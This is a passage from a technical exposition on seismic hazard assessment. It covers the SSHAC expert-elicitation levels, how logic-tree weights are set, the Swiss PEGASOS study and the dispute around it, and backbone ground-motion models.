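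The peer review panel decides whether the team considered the full range of evidence and gave adequate reasons for its choices, but it does not have to agree with the team's models. Reviewers should not suggest weights, because they would later be reviewing their own work.

In practice the field is too small to keep these roles completely separate. Hanks and colleagues counted only five or six acknowledged leaders in US ground-motion work, who had appeared in one major study after another for 20 years. The NRC therefore allows a team member to argue for their own model during a workshop, as long as everyone present knows about the change of role and the member then returns to being impartial. Some experts have used these sessions to point out weaknesses in their own models, and a few have recommended that their models not be used. The NRC also advises participants to declare conflicts of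 interest, which do not automatically disqualify them.

### A Level 3 study, step by step

The sponsor chooses the study level, preferably after talking to the regulator, and appoints a project manager. The manager and a senior technical coordinator then write the project plan, which specifies what the engineers need, such as the depth in the ground at which to calculate the shaking and the annual frequencies of interest. The manager helps to choose the team leaders, who pick their own team members. The manager also chooses the chair of the participatory peer review panel, which reviews the plan before the main work starts.

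**Database.** The teams gather published papers, earthquake catalogs, maps, and unpublished reports from companies and universities. They can also commission new work, such as dating the deposits along a fault, if it could reduce an important uncertainty in time for the study. The new data may instead show that the earlier estimate of the uncertainty was too small.

**Workshop on data.** The first workshop identifies the questions that affect the hazard most and the data that could answer them. The hazard analyst may present trial calculations, and resource experts describe their data sets. Workshops typically last three to five days and bring together 25 to 50 people. The source team might meet from Monday to Wednesday and the ground-motion team from Wednesday to Friday, sharing a day because each team depends on the other's choices. In the Swiss PEGASOS study, the ground-motion experts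 learned about some of the source experts' decisions late in the project, which caused extra work and delay.

**Workshop on rival models.** At the second workshop, proponents present competing models and the team asks about their assumptions and weak points. Ideally, proponents of rival models for the same question speak one after another. The team leader presents the models of important proponents who cannot attend, and helps weak speakers so that the team does not judge a model by how well someone presented it. The peer reviewers mostly observe at the first two workshops. They can raise concerns at the end of each day and send written comments afterward, and the team leaders reply in writing.

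**Working meetings and preliminary tree.** The teams build their models between the workshops, in closed meetings of three to five days. The NRC suggests at least four such meetings, with one or two reviewers observing. After the second workshop, each team drafts a preliminary logic tree with branches and weights and sends it to the hazard analyst in a hazard input document. This document lists the nodes, branches, weights and data files but omits the reasons for them. Team members check it themselves so the analyst does not have to guess what they meant.

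**Feedback workshop.** At the third workshop, the analyst shows which parts of the preliminary trees affect the hazard and its uncertainty most. The reviewers, until now observers, question the team directly. The NRC changed their role at this workshop because a serious objection is much easier to deal with then than after the team has written its report.

**Final tree and report.** The team revises its tree in at least one more working meeting and explains the final version to the panel. The analyst then runs the final calculations, and the team drafts a report for the panel to review. The report must cover all the data and models the team considered, including those it did not use.

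The panel ends its work with a closure letter to the sponsor. The letter gives the panel's judgment on whether the project met the requirements of its study level and whether the team justified and documented its technical decisions. The regulator can then accept the study, accept it with exceptions, or reject it.

### How the other levels differ

All four levels have the same goal, and the higher ones involve more people and more contact between them.

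| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who build the trees | About 2 | A small team, sometimes two | 5 or more per team | 5 to 10 individuals or 4 to 6 small teams per subject |
| Peer reviewers | At least 2 | At least 2 | 4 to 7 | 4 to 7 |
| Outside experts | Little or no contact | Contacted individually | Attend workshops | Attend workshops |
| Required workshops | None | None | At least 3 | At least 3 |

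Level 2 adds two steps to Level 1. The team must consult outside experts, even if only by phone or email, and have them confirm in writing that its notes of the conversation are accurate. It must also calculate the hazard with a preliminary model and use the results to revise the model. A sponsor who wants more assurance without paying for Level 3 can add a workshop or enlarge the team.

In a Level 4 study, each expert or small team builds a complete logic tree for sources or ground motion. A facilitator meets each one separately, tests their reasoning, and finally combines the trees, usually with equal weights. This has the advantage of producing several estimates of the distribution instead of one. The NRC regards Levels 3 and 4 as equally reliable for regulatory purposes, and most nuclear projects now choose Level 3. By 2018, every operating US plant had a Level 3 study.

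The NRC describes the cost differences without giving dollar amounts. The largest increase is between Levels 2 and 3, when the project starts to pay for workshops, travel and a much larger group. Level 4 costs somewhat more than Level 3 because the facilitator meets with each expert separately. Each meeting takes two or three days, so a single round with five experts takes 10 to 15 days, compared with three to five days for one team meeting.

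The time difference between Levels 3 and 4 is less clear. Hanks and colleagues list four Level 4 studies that took three or four years each. One was PEGASOS. The other three were for Yucca Mountain, the proposed US nuclear waste site in Nevada, and one of them dealt with seismic hazard and two with volcanic hazard. One of the four studies included a year's pause for drilling. But EPRI's Level 3 study of ground motion in eastern North America, which ended in 2004, also took four years. Its team kept going back to the proponents for comments on its models, which pushed the project toward Level 4. A later Level 3 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States was scheduled to take two years from 2008, but its report came out in 2012. Much of this time was idle. In the Level 4 projects, long gaps separated short bursts of work, and first-time participants forgot what they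 had learned during the gaps.

### Rules that shape the weights

The NRC tells teams to drop any model they consider indefensible, rather than give it a small weight to include everyone's ideas. It says that including such a model defeats the purpose of the evaluation, makes the tree larger, and can have unexpected effects on the hazard. The effect on the hazard can be large. Suppose a fourth ground-motion model, G4, joins the six-branch example and multiplies the source models' frequencies by 30. If the experts think G4 is wrong but give it a weight of 0.02, the mean rises from 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.16 × 10⁻⁴, and more than a quarter of the new mean comes from G4. The median and the 85th percentile stay at 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.0 × 10⁻⁴.

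Wrongly excluding a model has equally large effects. If G4 deserved a weight of 0.02, dropping it would cut the mean by a quarter. The rule therefore depends on a second rule, which requires the team to give written reasons for every weight and every excluded model. The reviewers examine those reasons and do not judge the weights in detail. They can object that the team had no good reason to reject G4, but they would not normally argue that its weight should be 0.02 instead of 0.05.

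Other rules target cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make when they use mental shortcuts. The NRC is especially concerned about overconfidence, which makes the range too narrow, and anchoring, in which people start from a number and adjust it too little. Experts also tend to favor models they know well, models by people they know, and explanations that make a good story. Team leaders are supposed to ask for the technical reasons behind each preference and question whether each range is wide enough.

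To prevent anchoring, the NRC suggests that analysts hide the actual level of shaking in early results. In the six-branch example, the analyst could take S1 with G2 as the base case, where the annual frequency of exceedance is 1 in 10,000 at 0.3 g. Dividing every level of shaking by 0.3 g turns that point into 1.0. The experts can then see that the choice of ground-motion model matters, because switching from G2 to G3 makes the frequency at that level four times higher, but they cannot see whether the site has high or low hazard. Hiding the level matters most when the sponsor has already chosen a reactor design with a fixed seismic limit, because experts who knew the numbers might come to favor a model that stays below it.

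The NRC also recommends that teams not write up their preliminary models in detail, because people who have spent weeks defending a model on paper are reluctant to change it. This reversed the agency's 1996 guidance for nuclear waste projects, which called for a full record of the experts' first judgments and the reasons for each revision. DOE declined to follow that guidance in the later volcanic study at Yucca Mountain, and Hanks and colleagues agreed that such records could discourage learning. Without them, however, outsiders cannot trace how the weights changed or check whether the experts changed their views because of evidence or group pressure.

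The NRC says that making experts aware of their biases is the most effective remedy, but it cites no particular study for this and admits that its summary of the psychology is probably out of date. Hiding the numbers from experts seems more reliable, since they cannot anchor on a figure they have never seen.

### Confidence without a test

The NRC states that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the center, body and range, and that a SSHAC study would be unnecessary if such a test existed. Confidence has to come from how faithfully the project followed the process and from the panel's endorsement.

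A team can consult everyone, document everything and satisfy its reviewers, and still get the wrong answer because the whole field shares a mistaken assumption. The small number of experts makes this more likely, since the team, the proponents and the reviewers may have learned from the same data and from each other. The people who vouch for the process are also often the people who designed it. Coppersmith, for example, sat on the 1997 committee and co-authored both the 2009 report and the 2018 guide.

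Hanks and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that a project can prove to a regulator only that it followed a structured, documented process which made the experts consider the views of the wider field. But experience has convinced them that Level 3 and 4 studies give the best available results. The NRC similarly argues that someone has to choose the models and weights, and that a process that forces the team to hear rival views and give reasons is less likely to miss something important than an analyst working alone.

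This is a good argument for preferring the process to unstructured judgment, but it does not show that the resulting weights are accurate. The NRC calls the benefit "regulatory assurance", meaning confidence that the team properly considered the available knowledge and represented the defensible interpretations. A study could provide that assurance and still greatly underestimate the hazard if the available knowledge was misleading.

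If differences between studies come mainly from procedure, two separate teams that follow the same procedure for the same site should get similar results. Level 3 depends on this, because it assumes a different team would have learned much the same from the workshops. The two volcanic studies at Yucca Mountain, with ten experts in the first and eight in the second, came closest to testing this, but the second had new data and the same facilitators, so it could not isolate the effect of the procedure. When Hanks and colleagues wrote in 2009, no one had repeated a full study with a different group of experts.

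## Combining experts, and the dispute over the Swiss PEGASOS study

A Level 3 team produces one logic tree for its subject, but the facilitator of a Level 4 study has to combine several. PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of the four Swiss nuclear power plant sites, set off a public dispute over whether this method works.

### Averaging trees or agreeing on one

Suppose Experts A and B accept the source models of the six-branch example but disagree about ground motion. A gives G1 a weight of 0.9 and G2 0.1, while B gives G2 0.1 and G3 0.9. The facilitator can average the two trees, giving each expert equal weight, or A and B can debate the evidence until both accept the example's original weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

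| Tree | Weights on G1, G2, G3 | Mean (10⁻⁴ per year) | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.52 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Expert B | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 5.18 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Average of A and B | 0.45, 0.1, 0.45 | 2.85 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| One agreed tree | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 2.37 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The averaged and agreed trees have the same median, and their means differ by 20 percent. But the averaged tree puts a tenth of its weight on the middle model, and 87 percent of the variance in its ground-motion factor comes from the gap between A and B, so its result depends heavily on who sits on the panel. Adding a third expert who thinks like A would cut the mean from 2.85 to 2.07. If all the experts, including the new one, held the agreed weights, the result would not change.

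Budnitz and colleagues prefer equal weights at Level 4, provided that the experts rely on one another's data and models to the same degree and are equally credible, and that the panel is an unbiased sample of the field. Workshops help meet the first condition, and careful selection of the experts helps meet the second.

An expert who holds an extreme view that the evidence does not support breaks the last condition. The committee describes a past study in which one expert was certain of earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale for earthquake effects, throughout the northwestern United States. Equal weighting on a panel of five would give that view a weight of 1/5. If the expert concedes that only one seismologist in a hundred would agree, the facilitator can reduce the weight to 1/100 without ruling on who is right.

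The choice of weights for the experts can change the mean a great deal. Suppose four members of a panel accept the agreed tree and the fifth puts all the weight on G4, the model that multiplies the source models' frequencies by 30. With equal weights, the mean is 10.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times what the other four would give. With a weight of 1/100 for the fifth expert, it is 2.76 × 10⁻⁴. A low outlier has less effect. With equal weights, a fifth expert certain of G1 would lower the mean only to 1.98 × 10⁻⁴. The committee advises facilitators not to start an argument over weights that hardly affect the answer.

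In rare cases the facilitator can abandon fixed weights. If two experts differ because only one trusts some disputed evidence, the facilitator may draw a new curve that counts the evidence only where it seems relevant. The facilitator must then publish both experts' curves and the reasons for the new one.

### Weights earned on test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed basing experts' weights on their answers to test questions, so that the facilitator would not have to choose. His 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty* describes this approach, called the classical model, in which the analyst knows the answers to the questions and the experts do not. For each question, an expert typically gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Over many questions, the true value should fall below the 5th percentile 5 percent of the time, between the 5th and 50th 45 percent of the time, and so on.

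The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from the expected pattern at least as much as the expert being scored. With 20 questions, the expected counts in the four intervals are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. An overconfident expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose ranges missed the truth half the time, scores about 0.0001. The information score rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the analyst can set it to zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so overconfident experts lose nearly all their weight even if their ranges are narrow.

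Good test questions are hard to find in seismology. Zanetti and colleagues point out that strong earthquakes are too rare, and the records too short, to measure expert performance easily. An analyst could ask about small earthquakes, but skill at predicting those may not carry over to a magnitude 7 directly beneath a reactor. Budnitz and colleagues drew on Cooke's book, but they thought the mathematical methods of their time left out too many important factors, so they relied on interaction among experts instead.

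The members of a Level 3 team argue until they settle on one logic tree, so nobody has to average anything afterward. However, a strong personality may dominate the group. A Level 4 panel gives some protection against this because it produces several trees, which show how far the evaluators differ.

### Four senses of consensus

Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four things that experts might mean when they say they agree.

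| What the experts agree on | How this would look in the six-branch example |
|---|---|
| One model or value | Everyone believes G2 |
| One probability distribution | Everyone personally gives G1, G2 and G3 weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 |
| A distribution that represents the panel | The experts hold different weights but accept 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 as a fair summary of the group |
| A distribution that represents the wider community | They accept 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 as a fair summary of what all informed specialists would think |

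The committee aimed for agreement on the wider community's view. It expected this to be the easiest kind of agreement to reach, because experts can acknowledge that the field is divided without giving up their own positions. It regarded agreement on a single model as almost impossible for contested questions and warned that pushing for it could hide real uncertainty. In the committee's own ground-motion workshops, experts disagreed about which model they would use if they could use only one, but they gave remarkably similar weights when the organizers asked them to weight all the models.

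To learn the community's view, the facilitator asks each expert for two estimates. The first is the expert's own, with its uncertainty, and the second is what the expert thinks the whole field would conclude from the same information. The two can differ without contradiction. If most of the panel say their own estimates are lower than the field's would be, the facilitator learns that the panel is a biased sample.

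Even if everyone agrees on what the panel or the community thinks, those opinions may all be wrong about the ground. The NRC's later goal of capturing technically defensible interpretations is closer to the second row of the table, since it requires a team to judge what the evidence supports.

### How PEGASOS worked and what it found

In 1999 the Swiss nuclear regulator, then called HSK and now ENSI, required the nuclear plants to update their seismic hazard assessments. The operators commissioned a Level 4 study and hired Nagra, the Swiss radioactive waste cooperative, to manage it. PEGASOS ran from 2000 to 2004 and was the first SSHAC study outside the United States. Four teams of three experts modeled earthquake sources, five experts working individually modeled ground motion on rock, and four more modeled the effect of the soil at each site. The evaluators were European, and the facilitators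 came from the United States, where people had experience with the process.

Musson, Sellami and Brustle (2009), in *Preparing a seismic hazard model for Switzerland*, describe the work of one source team. The organizers expected each team to consider the range of opinion in the wider field, so that the four teams together would cover that range more or less completely. Four source models, five ground-motion models and four soil models make 80 combinations of experts, and the branches inside them bring the total to the 10²⁶ mentioned earlier. The analysts had to condense the trees, a step they called "pinching", and set accuracy limits for it.

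*Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2004) reported a wide range of results. For the ground motion on rock with a mean exceedance frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the 85th percentile of that frequency was 20 times the 15th. The same ratio is 13 in the six-branch example and was 30 in the Yucca Mountain study. Most of the uncertainty came from the median ground motion. Small Swiss earthquakes shake the ground less than small earthquakes elsewhere in Europe, and the experts could not settle whether the same is true of large ones.

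Differences between the experts contributed less to the total uncertainty than the range each expert gave individually. In that respect, PEGASOS resembled the agreed tree more than the average of A and B. Abrahamson and colleagues took this as a sign that each expert had tried to consider the whole field's views. The same result would also be expected if the experts had come to think alike after sharing data and workshops for four years, and the calculation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

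PEGASOS results also differed from those of earlier studies of the same sites, mainly because the earlier studies had not properly accounted for the scatter in ground motion. When Abrahamson and colleagues added the scatter to the old calculations, the results were comparable to those of PEGASOS. As with Fault A, leaving out the scatter cuts off the hazard curve at high ground motions, so such an omission can easily affect the results more than disagreements among experts do.

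### The refinement project and the regulator's own model

The regulator concluded in its 2004 review that the range of PEGASOS results might be somewhat too wide, mainly because separate panels had assessed ground motion on rock and on soil. From 2008 to 2013 the operators' association, swissnuclear, ran the PEGASOS Refinement Project to narrow the range with soil measurements from the sites and ground-motion models made for Switzerland. Two ground-motion experts resigned about halfway through, and a single expert replaced them. The new mean hazard was generally lower than in PEGASOS, but some medians were comparable.

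ENSI (2015) accepted the ground-motion and soil models but rejected the source model, and with it the hazard results. The project had planned only limited work on sources because it expected changes there to have little effect. The source experts finished in 2011. Their changes had substantially lowered the hazard, but this emerged only two years later, at the project's summary meeting. The project had not planned another session with them and did not add one. It also decided not to carry out some evaluations they had requested.

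In its response, swissnuclear (2015) listed six criticisms, including the treatment of maximum magnitudes, earthquake rates and depths, and stressed that participatory reviewers are supposed to follow the work as it happens. ENSI had raised several of these points during the project, and asked for more work on maximum magnitudes as early as October 2008. The failure was in the feedback step that the SSHAC procedure requires, because the experts never saw how their models affected the result and so could not reconsider them.

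ENSI then replaced the rejected source model with the Swiss Seismological Service's 2015 model and kept the project's other parts. According to ENSI's *Updated seismic hazard assumptions require new safety cases to be drawn up*, the combined model gave higher results in most cases than either of the original studies. ENSI told the plants to use it and to prove again, in stages up to the end of 2020, that they could withstand a very rare earthquake.

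Renault (2017), writing as managing director of swissnuclear, gives the sponsor's view in *Robustness and Stability of PSHA Results*. At one site, the shaking with a mean frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year was 0.269 g in the refinement project and 0.297 g in the hybrid. Renault considers this 10 percent increase minor beside the project's uncertainty, since the 95th percentile was about 3.4 times the 5th. He suggests treating only changes above 20 percent as significant. He adds that sponsors find it hard to justify such expensive studies if the regulator may impose a higher hazard anyway.

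On a hazard curve as steep as Vogtle's, 10 percent more shaking would raise the frequency of exceeding a given level by about 40 percent. Renault's comparison also covers only one of the four sites.

The same comparison gives some evidence on whether separate groups reach similar answers, which no one had tested with a full repeat study by 2009. After Renault adjusted for differences in rock type, the Seismological Service's results at that site were close to the refinement project's, although the Service's experts worked independently and used different methods. However, they may have benefited from the project's earlier work, and both groups used the same Swiss data. The agreement suggests that the results are reproducible but doesn't show that they are correct.

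### Klügel's objections

Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen plant, one of the four sites, attacked PEGASOS before its report was public. Klügel (2005), in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method*, appeared in the journal *Engineering Geology*. With the restatement in Klügel (2006), the main argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists do not understand the physics of earthquakes well enough, and expert opinion cannot fill the gap.
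2. The SSHAC method cannot correctly represent how large numbers of uncertain parameters depend on one another.
3. Its results are therefore ambiguous.
4. Separate calculations, which Klügel offered as validation, give different answers from PEGASOS.

Musson, Toro and eight colleagues (2005) replied in the same journal with *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*. Three of the ten were authors of the PEGASOS report, and another was a member of one of its source teams. They objected that readers could not judge the attack without the report, called some of Klügel's arguments about uncertainty misconceived, and said that the validation exercises were merely more hazard calculations, often with questionable assumptions. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Klügel's employer had to meet whatever hazard the regulator accepted and the respondents were defending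 their own work.

The reply is right that when two models with different assumptions disagree, only observations could show which is wrong. But this doesn't show that PEGASOS was correct. Renault concedes that a good study uses all the available data, which leaves nothing independent to test it against.

Klügel is right that asking an expert about a fault adds no measurements of it. But this does not undermine logic trees, which are meant to record how uncertain the experts are given the data they have. Without the experts, one analyst would have to make the same choices. His objection does apply to anyone who treats the mean hazard as a measurement.

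Klügel's point about dependence is partly right. A tree can represent dependence, as the paired values of *a* and *b* and the conditional weights in the six-branch example show. But experts must specify each link, and in a tree with 10²⁶ combinations, divided among separate panels, they can easily miss some. The regulator had a similar concern about the separate assessments of rock and soil.

An inflated range also raises the mean. If the frequency has a lognormal distribution and the 85th percentile is 20 times the 15th, the mean is 2.8 times the median. If the ratio is 10, the mean is 1.9 times the median, so narrowing the range from 20 to 10 would cut the mean by 35 percent with no change in the median. Renault reports this pattern at the site he examined, where the median stayed about the same after PEGASOS and the mean fell as the upper percentiles came down. The fall does not measure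 how much uncertainty PEGASOS had counted twice, because the later studies also changed the source and ground-motion models.

Zanetti and colleagues report that in 2011 Klügel listed five principles for using experts, which draw on Cooke's work. Results should be reproducible, experts accountable for their judgments, those judgments testable against data, and the pooling neutral and fair. SSHAC documentation serves reproducibility and accountability fairly well. Klügel's criticism is strongest on the empirical check, which is largely missing, although the shortage of strong earthquakes that makes experts hard to test would hamper any alternative too.

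### Who owns the result

Zanetti and colleagues raise a different objection, about responsibility. The scientist who proposed a model believes in that model, not in the average. The integrator promises only to represent the field's views faithfully and need not agree with every input. Neither has vouched for the accuracy of the final hazard curve, so it is "no one's model". They compare this with the "problem of many hands" in the ethics of technology, where so many people contribute to a project that no one can say who was responsible for a failure.

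They also expect it to affect behavior. Scientists might take less care over a model that will be only one branch among many, and integrators might include weak models because their job is to show the full range of opinion.

Budnitz and colleagues had complained of diffuse responsibility in earlier studies, so they hold the integrator responsible for the accuracy and completeness of the results as well as for the process. Zanetti and colleagues reply that this merges responsibility for combining the views with responsibility for the estimate itself, and that an integrator who only reports a community's opinions cannot fully accept responsibility for the estimate.

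The objection is weaker for a Level 3 study under the current guidance, because the team judges the evidence itself and must defend the whole tree. Its members therefore present the weights as a measure of their own uncertainty, which is the second kind of consensus in the table above. They need not believe that the mean is the true frequency, just as no one expects a die to roll 3.5.

Ownership also requires that experts see the final result and have a chance to change their models. The source experts in the Swiss refinement project never got that chance. ENSI's hybrid is further from the ideal because it joins one group's source model to another group's ground-motion and soil models, and neither group built or defended the combination. ENSI is responsible for the combination because it commissioned the work and imposed the result on the plants.

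## Ground-motion branches: published models or one scaled backbone model

In PEGASOS, as in many other hazard studies, most of the uncertainty came from the median ground motion, so the ground-motion branches need more care than any other part of the tree. For years, analysts filled these branches with published equations. Many now choose a single equation, called the backbone model, and fill the branches with adjusted and scaled copies of it.

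### Weighting published models in the SHARE project

The European SHARE project (Seismic Hazard Harmonization in Europe), which began in 2009, was unusually systematic in following the older practice. *Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe* (Delavaud, Cotton and colleagues, 2012) describes how the team chose models for settings from the old, rigid crust around the Baltic to the subduction zones of the Mediterranean. They started with more than 250 published models and excluded those that, for example, covered an irrelevant tectonic setting, were poorly documented or had been replaced by a newer version. This left 19 models for active shallow crust, 8 for subduction zones and 6 for stable continental regions. None of the subduction models came from Europe, and all but one of the stable-region models came from eastern North America.

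Six experts had five weeks to weight the candidate ground-motion models. They worked separately, without seeing how the models performed against data, and the project did not tell them how to assign weights. Some weighted only two to four models, which they thought were enough to cover the uncertainty. Others included many or all of the candidates and gave the weakest less than 0.1 each. Several asked what the weights were supposed to represent.

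Meanwhile, other members of the project scored the models against recorded earthquakes with a measure called the average negative log-likelihood:

$$LLH(g) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 g(x_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of recordings, *x_i* is one recorded ground motion, and *g*(*x_i*) is the probability density that model *g* gives to that value for an earthquake of that size and distance. A low score is good. A model gets one if the recordings fall near its median and its stated scatter matches the real scatter. An extra point on the score means that the model gave a typical recording half the probability density. The scores can therefore be turned into weights:

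$$w_i = \frac{2^{-LLH_i}}{\sum_k 2^{-LLH_k}}$$

For subduction zones, the project had only 65 recordings, all from Greece. The table shows the resulting weights alongside the experts' views and the final decision.

| Model | Origin of its data | Score | Weight from the score | Support among the six experts | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Lee | Taiwan | 1.979 | 0.216 | No majority | 0.2 |
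| Zhao and colleagues | Japan | 1.988 | 0.215 | Majority | 0.4 |
| Youngs and colleagues | Worldwide | 2.206 | 0.185 | Majority | 0.2 |
| Kanno and colleagues | Japan | 2.499 | 0.151 | No majority | 0 |
| McVerry and colleagues | New Zealand | 2.500 | 0.150 | No majority | 0 |
| Atkinson and Boore | Worldwide | 3.344 | 0.084 | All six | 0.2 |

The project settled the final weights by discussion rather than calculating them from the other columns. Delavaud and colleagues advise against using the score-based weights directly, because scoring each model separately and then rescaling the results does not produce probabilities. The score also counts every recording equally, although recordings of the same earthquake tend to depart from a model in the same direction. Mak, Clements and Schorlemmer examine this problem in *Empirical Evaluation of Hierarchical Ground-Motion Models*. The Atkinson and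 Boore model kept a weight of 0.2 because every expert had chosen it, even though it fitted the Greek data worst.

Active shallow crust had far more data, with 1,533 recordings from Europe and 1,755 from elsewhere. The final weights for shaking periods up to 3 seconds were 0.35 for Akkar and Bommer, 0.35 for Cauzzi and Faccioli, 0.20 for Chiou and Youngs, and 0.10 for Zhao and colleagues. An Italian model that scored best on the European recordings got no weight, in keeping with the experts' preference for models built from wider data.

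The team compared these weights with six alternative sets. The calculated shaking changed by about 3 to 15 percent on average. Delavaud and colleagues concluded that the choice of models matters more than the weights. But on a hazard curve as steep as Istanbul's, a 15 percent increase in calculated shaking raises the frequency of exceeding a given level by about 40 percent.

### Problems with a set of published models

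Published models are not independent, because developers often fit their equations to the same recordings and some work on several models. In the western United States, five modeling teams used a common database and talked to each other throughout the project. The US Geological Survey (USGS) judged that the five results were too similar to represent the real uncertainty.

Similar models can also distort the mean. In the six-branch example, equal weights on G1, G2 and G3 give a mean hazard of 2.47 × 10⁻⁴ per year. If another team publishes a near-copy of G1 and the analyst gives all four models a weight of 1/4, the mean falls by 21 percent to 1.96 × 10⁻⁴ per year, even though the near-copy adds no new information about earthquakes.

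Another problem is pinching, in which the models' predictions converge for a particular combination of magnitude, distance and shaking period. (The PEGASOS analysts used the same word for condensing a logic tree.) Some pinching is reasonable, because models should agree where they are all fitted to plenty of data. But the spread of the western US models tends to shrink as magnitude increases and recordings become scarcer. Agreement at large magnitudes may only mean that the developers made similar assumptions.

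The number of available models also tends to be smallest in the regions that seismologists know least about. Weatherill and Cotton (2020), in *A ground motion logic tree for seismic hazard analysis*, note that the 2013 European hazard model, which used the SHARE trees, had only two ground-motion models for the Baltic region but four to six for the active regions of Europe. The Baltic tree's uncertainty was therefore only the difference between two equations, both from eastern North America. With one published model, the tree would have had no ground-motion uncertainty.

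Finally, the uncertainty in a tree depends on how much its models' predictions differ as well as on their weights. Analysts measure it with σ_μ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the median shaking across the weighted branches. In SHARE's tests for active crust, two of the four models gave about 30 percent more shaking than the other two in broad source zones. The higher pair had a combined weight of 0.55. If the models in each pair agreed exactly, σ_μ would be ln 1.3 × √(0.55 × 0.45), or 0.13. Near faults, a different pair was higher by about 60 percent, also with a combined weight of 0.55, so the same calculation with the same four weights gives a σ_μ of about 0.23.

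Douglas, in *Capturing geographically-varying uncertainty in earthquake ground motion models*, estimates the spread from published hazard results instead. The method uses an approximation by Toro for the ratio *R* of mean to median shaking at a given exceedance frequency:

$$R = \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, k\, \sigma_\mu^2\right)$$

Here *k* is the slope of the hazard curve on logarithmic axes, usually between 1 and 4. At Mühleberg, a Swiss nuclear site, solving for σ_μ gives 0.18 for the 2013 European model and 0.41 for PEGASOS. The mean shaking was therefore about 3 percent above the median in the European model and about 20 percent above in PEGASOS. The method attributes all the uncertainty in the hazard to ground motion, so both values of σ_μ are probably somewhat high. Even so, the two studies cannot both have represented the uncertainty correctly. Douglas thinks that the regional models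 are too narrow, especially for stable areas.

### How a backbone model works

An analyst who uses a backbone model starts by choosing an equation that is easy to adapt. Bommer and Stafford, in *Selecting ground-motion models for site-specific PSHA*, contrast this with the usual search for models that already apply to the region. Such models are rare outside the few places with abundant recordings. According to Boore, Youngs and colleagues (2022), in *Construction of a Ground-Motion Logic Tree through Host-to-Target Region Adjustments*, a suitable equation must separate the effects of the earthquake source from those of the path through the crust, so that the analyst can change one without affecting the other. Shaking must also increase with magnitude in line with theory, and the analyst needs good estimates of conditions in the region where the model's data came from. They consider the 2014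 model by Chiou and Youngs very suitable.

Analysts then adjust the model from its home region, called the host, to the region under study, called the target. Source adjustments mainly concern stress drop, the fall in stress on a fault when it slips, which affects how much rapid shaking an earthquake produces. Path adjustments concern how quickly the crust absorbs seismic waves. Site adjustments concern the stiffness of the ground and kappa, a measure of how strongly the rock near the surface damps rapid shaking.

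Campbell's 2003 method makes these adjustments with simulated earthquakes:

$$Y_{target}(m,r) = Y_{host}(m,r) \times \frac{S_{target}(m,r)}{S_{host}(m,r)}$$

*Y* is the median shaking from the ground-motion model, and *S* is the median from a simplified physical simulation that uses each region's values for properties such as stress drop and absorption. If the simulations give 0.12 g for the target and 0.10 g for the host, the analyst multiplies the model's prediction by 1.2. Small earthquakes in the target region can supply the simulation's inputs, even if no one has recorded a large one there. Boore and colleagues make each adjustment at its own node, with the source and path first and then the site, so a reader can see how much uncertainty each one adds.

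The last step is to scale the adjusted median up and down. If the total uncertainty in the median is σ_μ = 0.3, the three-point rule from the second section puts the outer branches 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the center. The three branches then multiply the median by e^(−0.4935) = 0.61, 1 and e^(0.4935) = 1.64. The table shows these factors applied to Fault A from the first section.

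| Branch | Weight | Factor | Median shaking | Frequency of exceeding 1 g, per year | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.185 | 0.61 | 0.23 g | 0.00005 | 1% |
| Middle | 0.63 | 1 | 0.376 g | 0.00043 | 42% |
| High | 0.185 | 1.64 | 0.62 g | 0.0020 | 57% |

The mean frequency is 0.00065 per year, about 50 percent higher than the middle branch alone. An analyst would get almost the same mean by keeping one branch and raising the scatter σ from 0.57 to √(0.57² + 0.3²) = 0.64, but would then have a single hazard curve instead of one for each branch.

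The same factors nearly reproduce the ground-motion models in the six-branch example. On a hazard curve with a slope of 2.5, multiplying the shaking by 0.61 or 1.64 multiplies the exceedance frequency by about 0.29 or 3.4, compared with 0.3 for G1 and 4 for G3. With a scaled backbone model, however, the analyst starts with the uncertainty and derives the branches from it, whereas with published models the uncertainty depends on which equations the analyst chooses.

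### A backbone that varies across Europe

The 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model replaced SHARE's sets of published models with backbone models. The main one, for shallow earthquakes, is a new equation fitted to 16,344 recordings of 786 earthquakes. *Innovations in Ground Motion Characterisation for the 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model* (Weatherill, Kotha and colleagues, 2020) explains how the team used the same recordings to decide how far to scale it.

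The fit allowed each region to differ from the European average in how energetic its earthquakes are and how fast its crust absorbs the waves. The differences between regions then gave a standard deviation for each of these two properties. The logic tree has three branches for the source and three for absorption, at −1.732, 0 and +1.732 standard deviations, with weights of 0.167, 0.666 and 0.167. Of the nine combinations, the central one has a weight of 0.44, and the four that combine two outer branches have about 0.03 each.

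A region with no recordings gets the full spread of source and absorption branches, because it could resemble any region with recordings. Where there were enough data, the team narrowed the absorption branches and centered them on local values. It grouped well-recorded regions into five clusters, which reflect differences such as faster absorption in much of the Apennines and slower absorption around the Alps and Pyrenees. The tree is therefore widest where least is known, which corrects the fault in SHARE's treatment of the Baltic. The team left the source branches the same everywhere, since most regions had too few earthquakes for a reliable local value.

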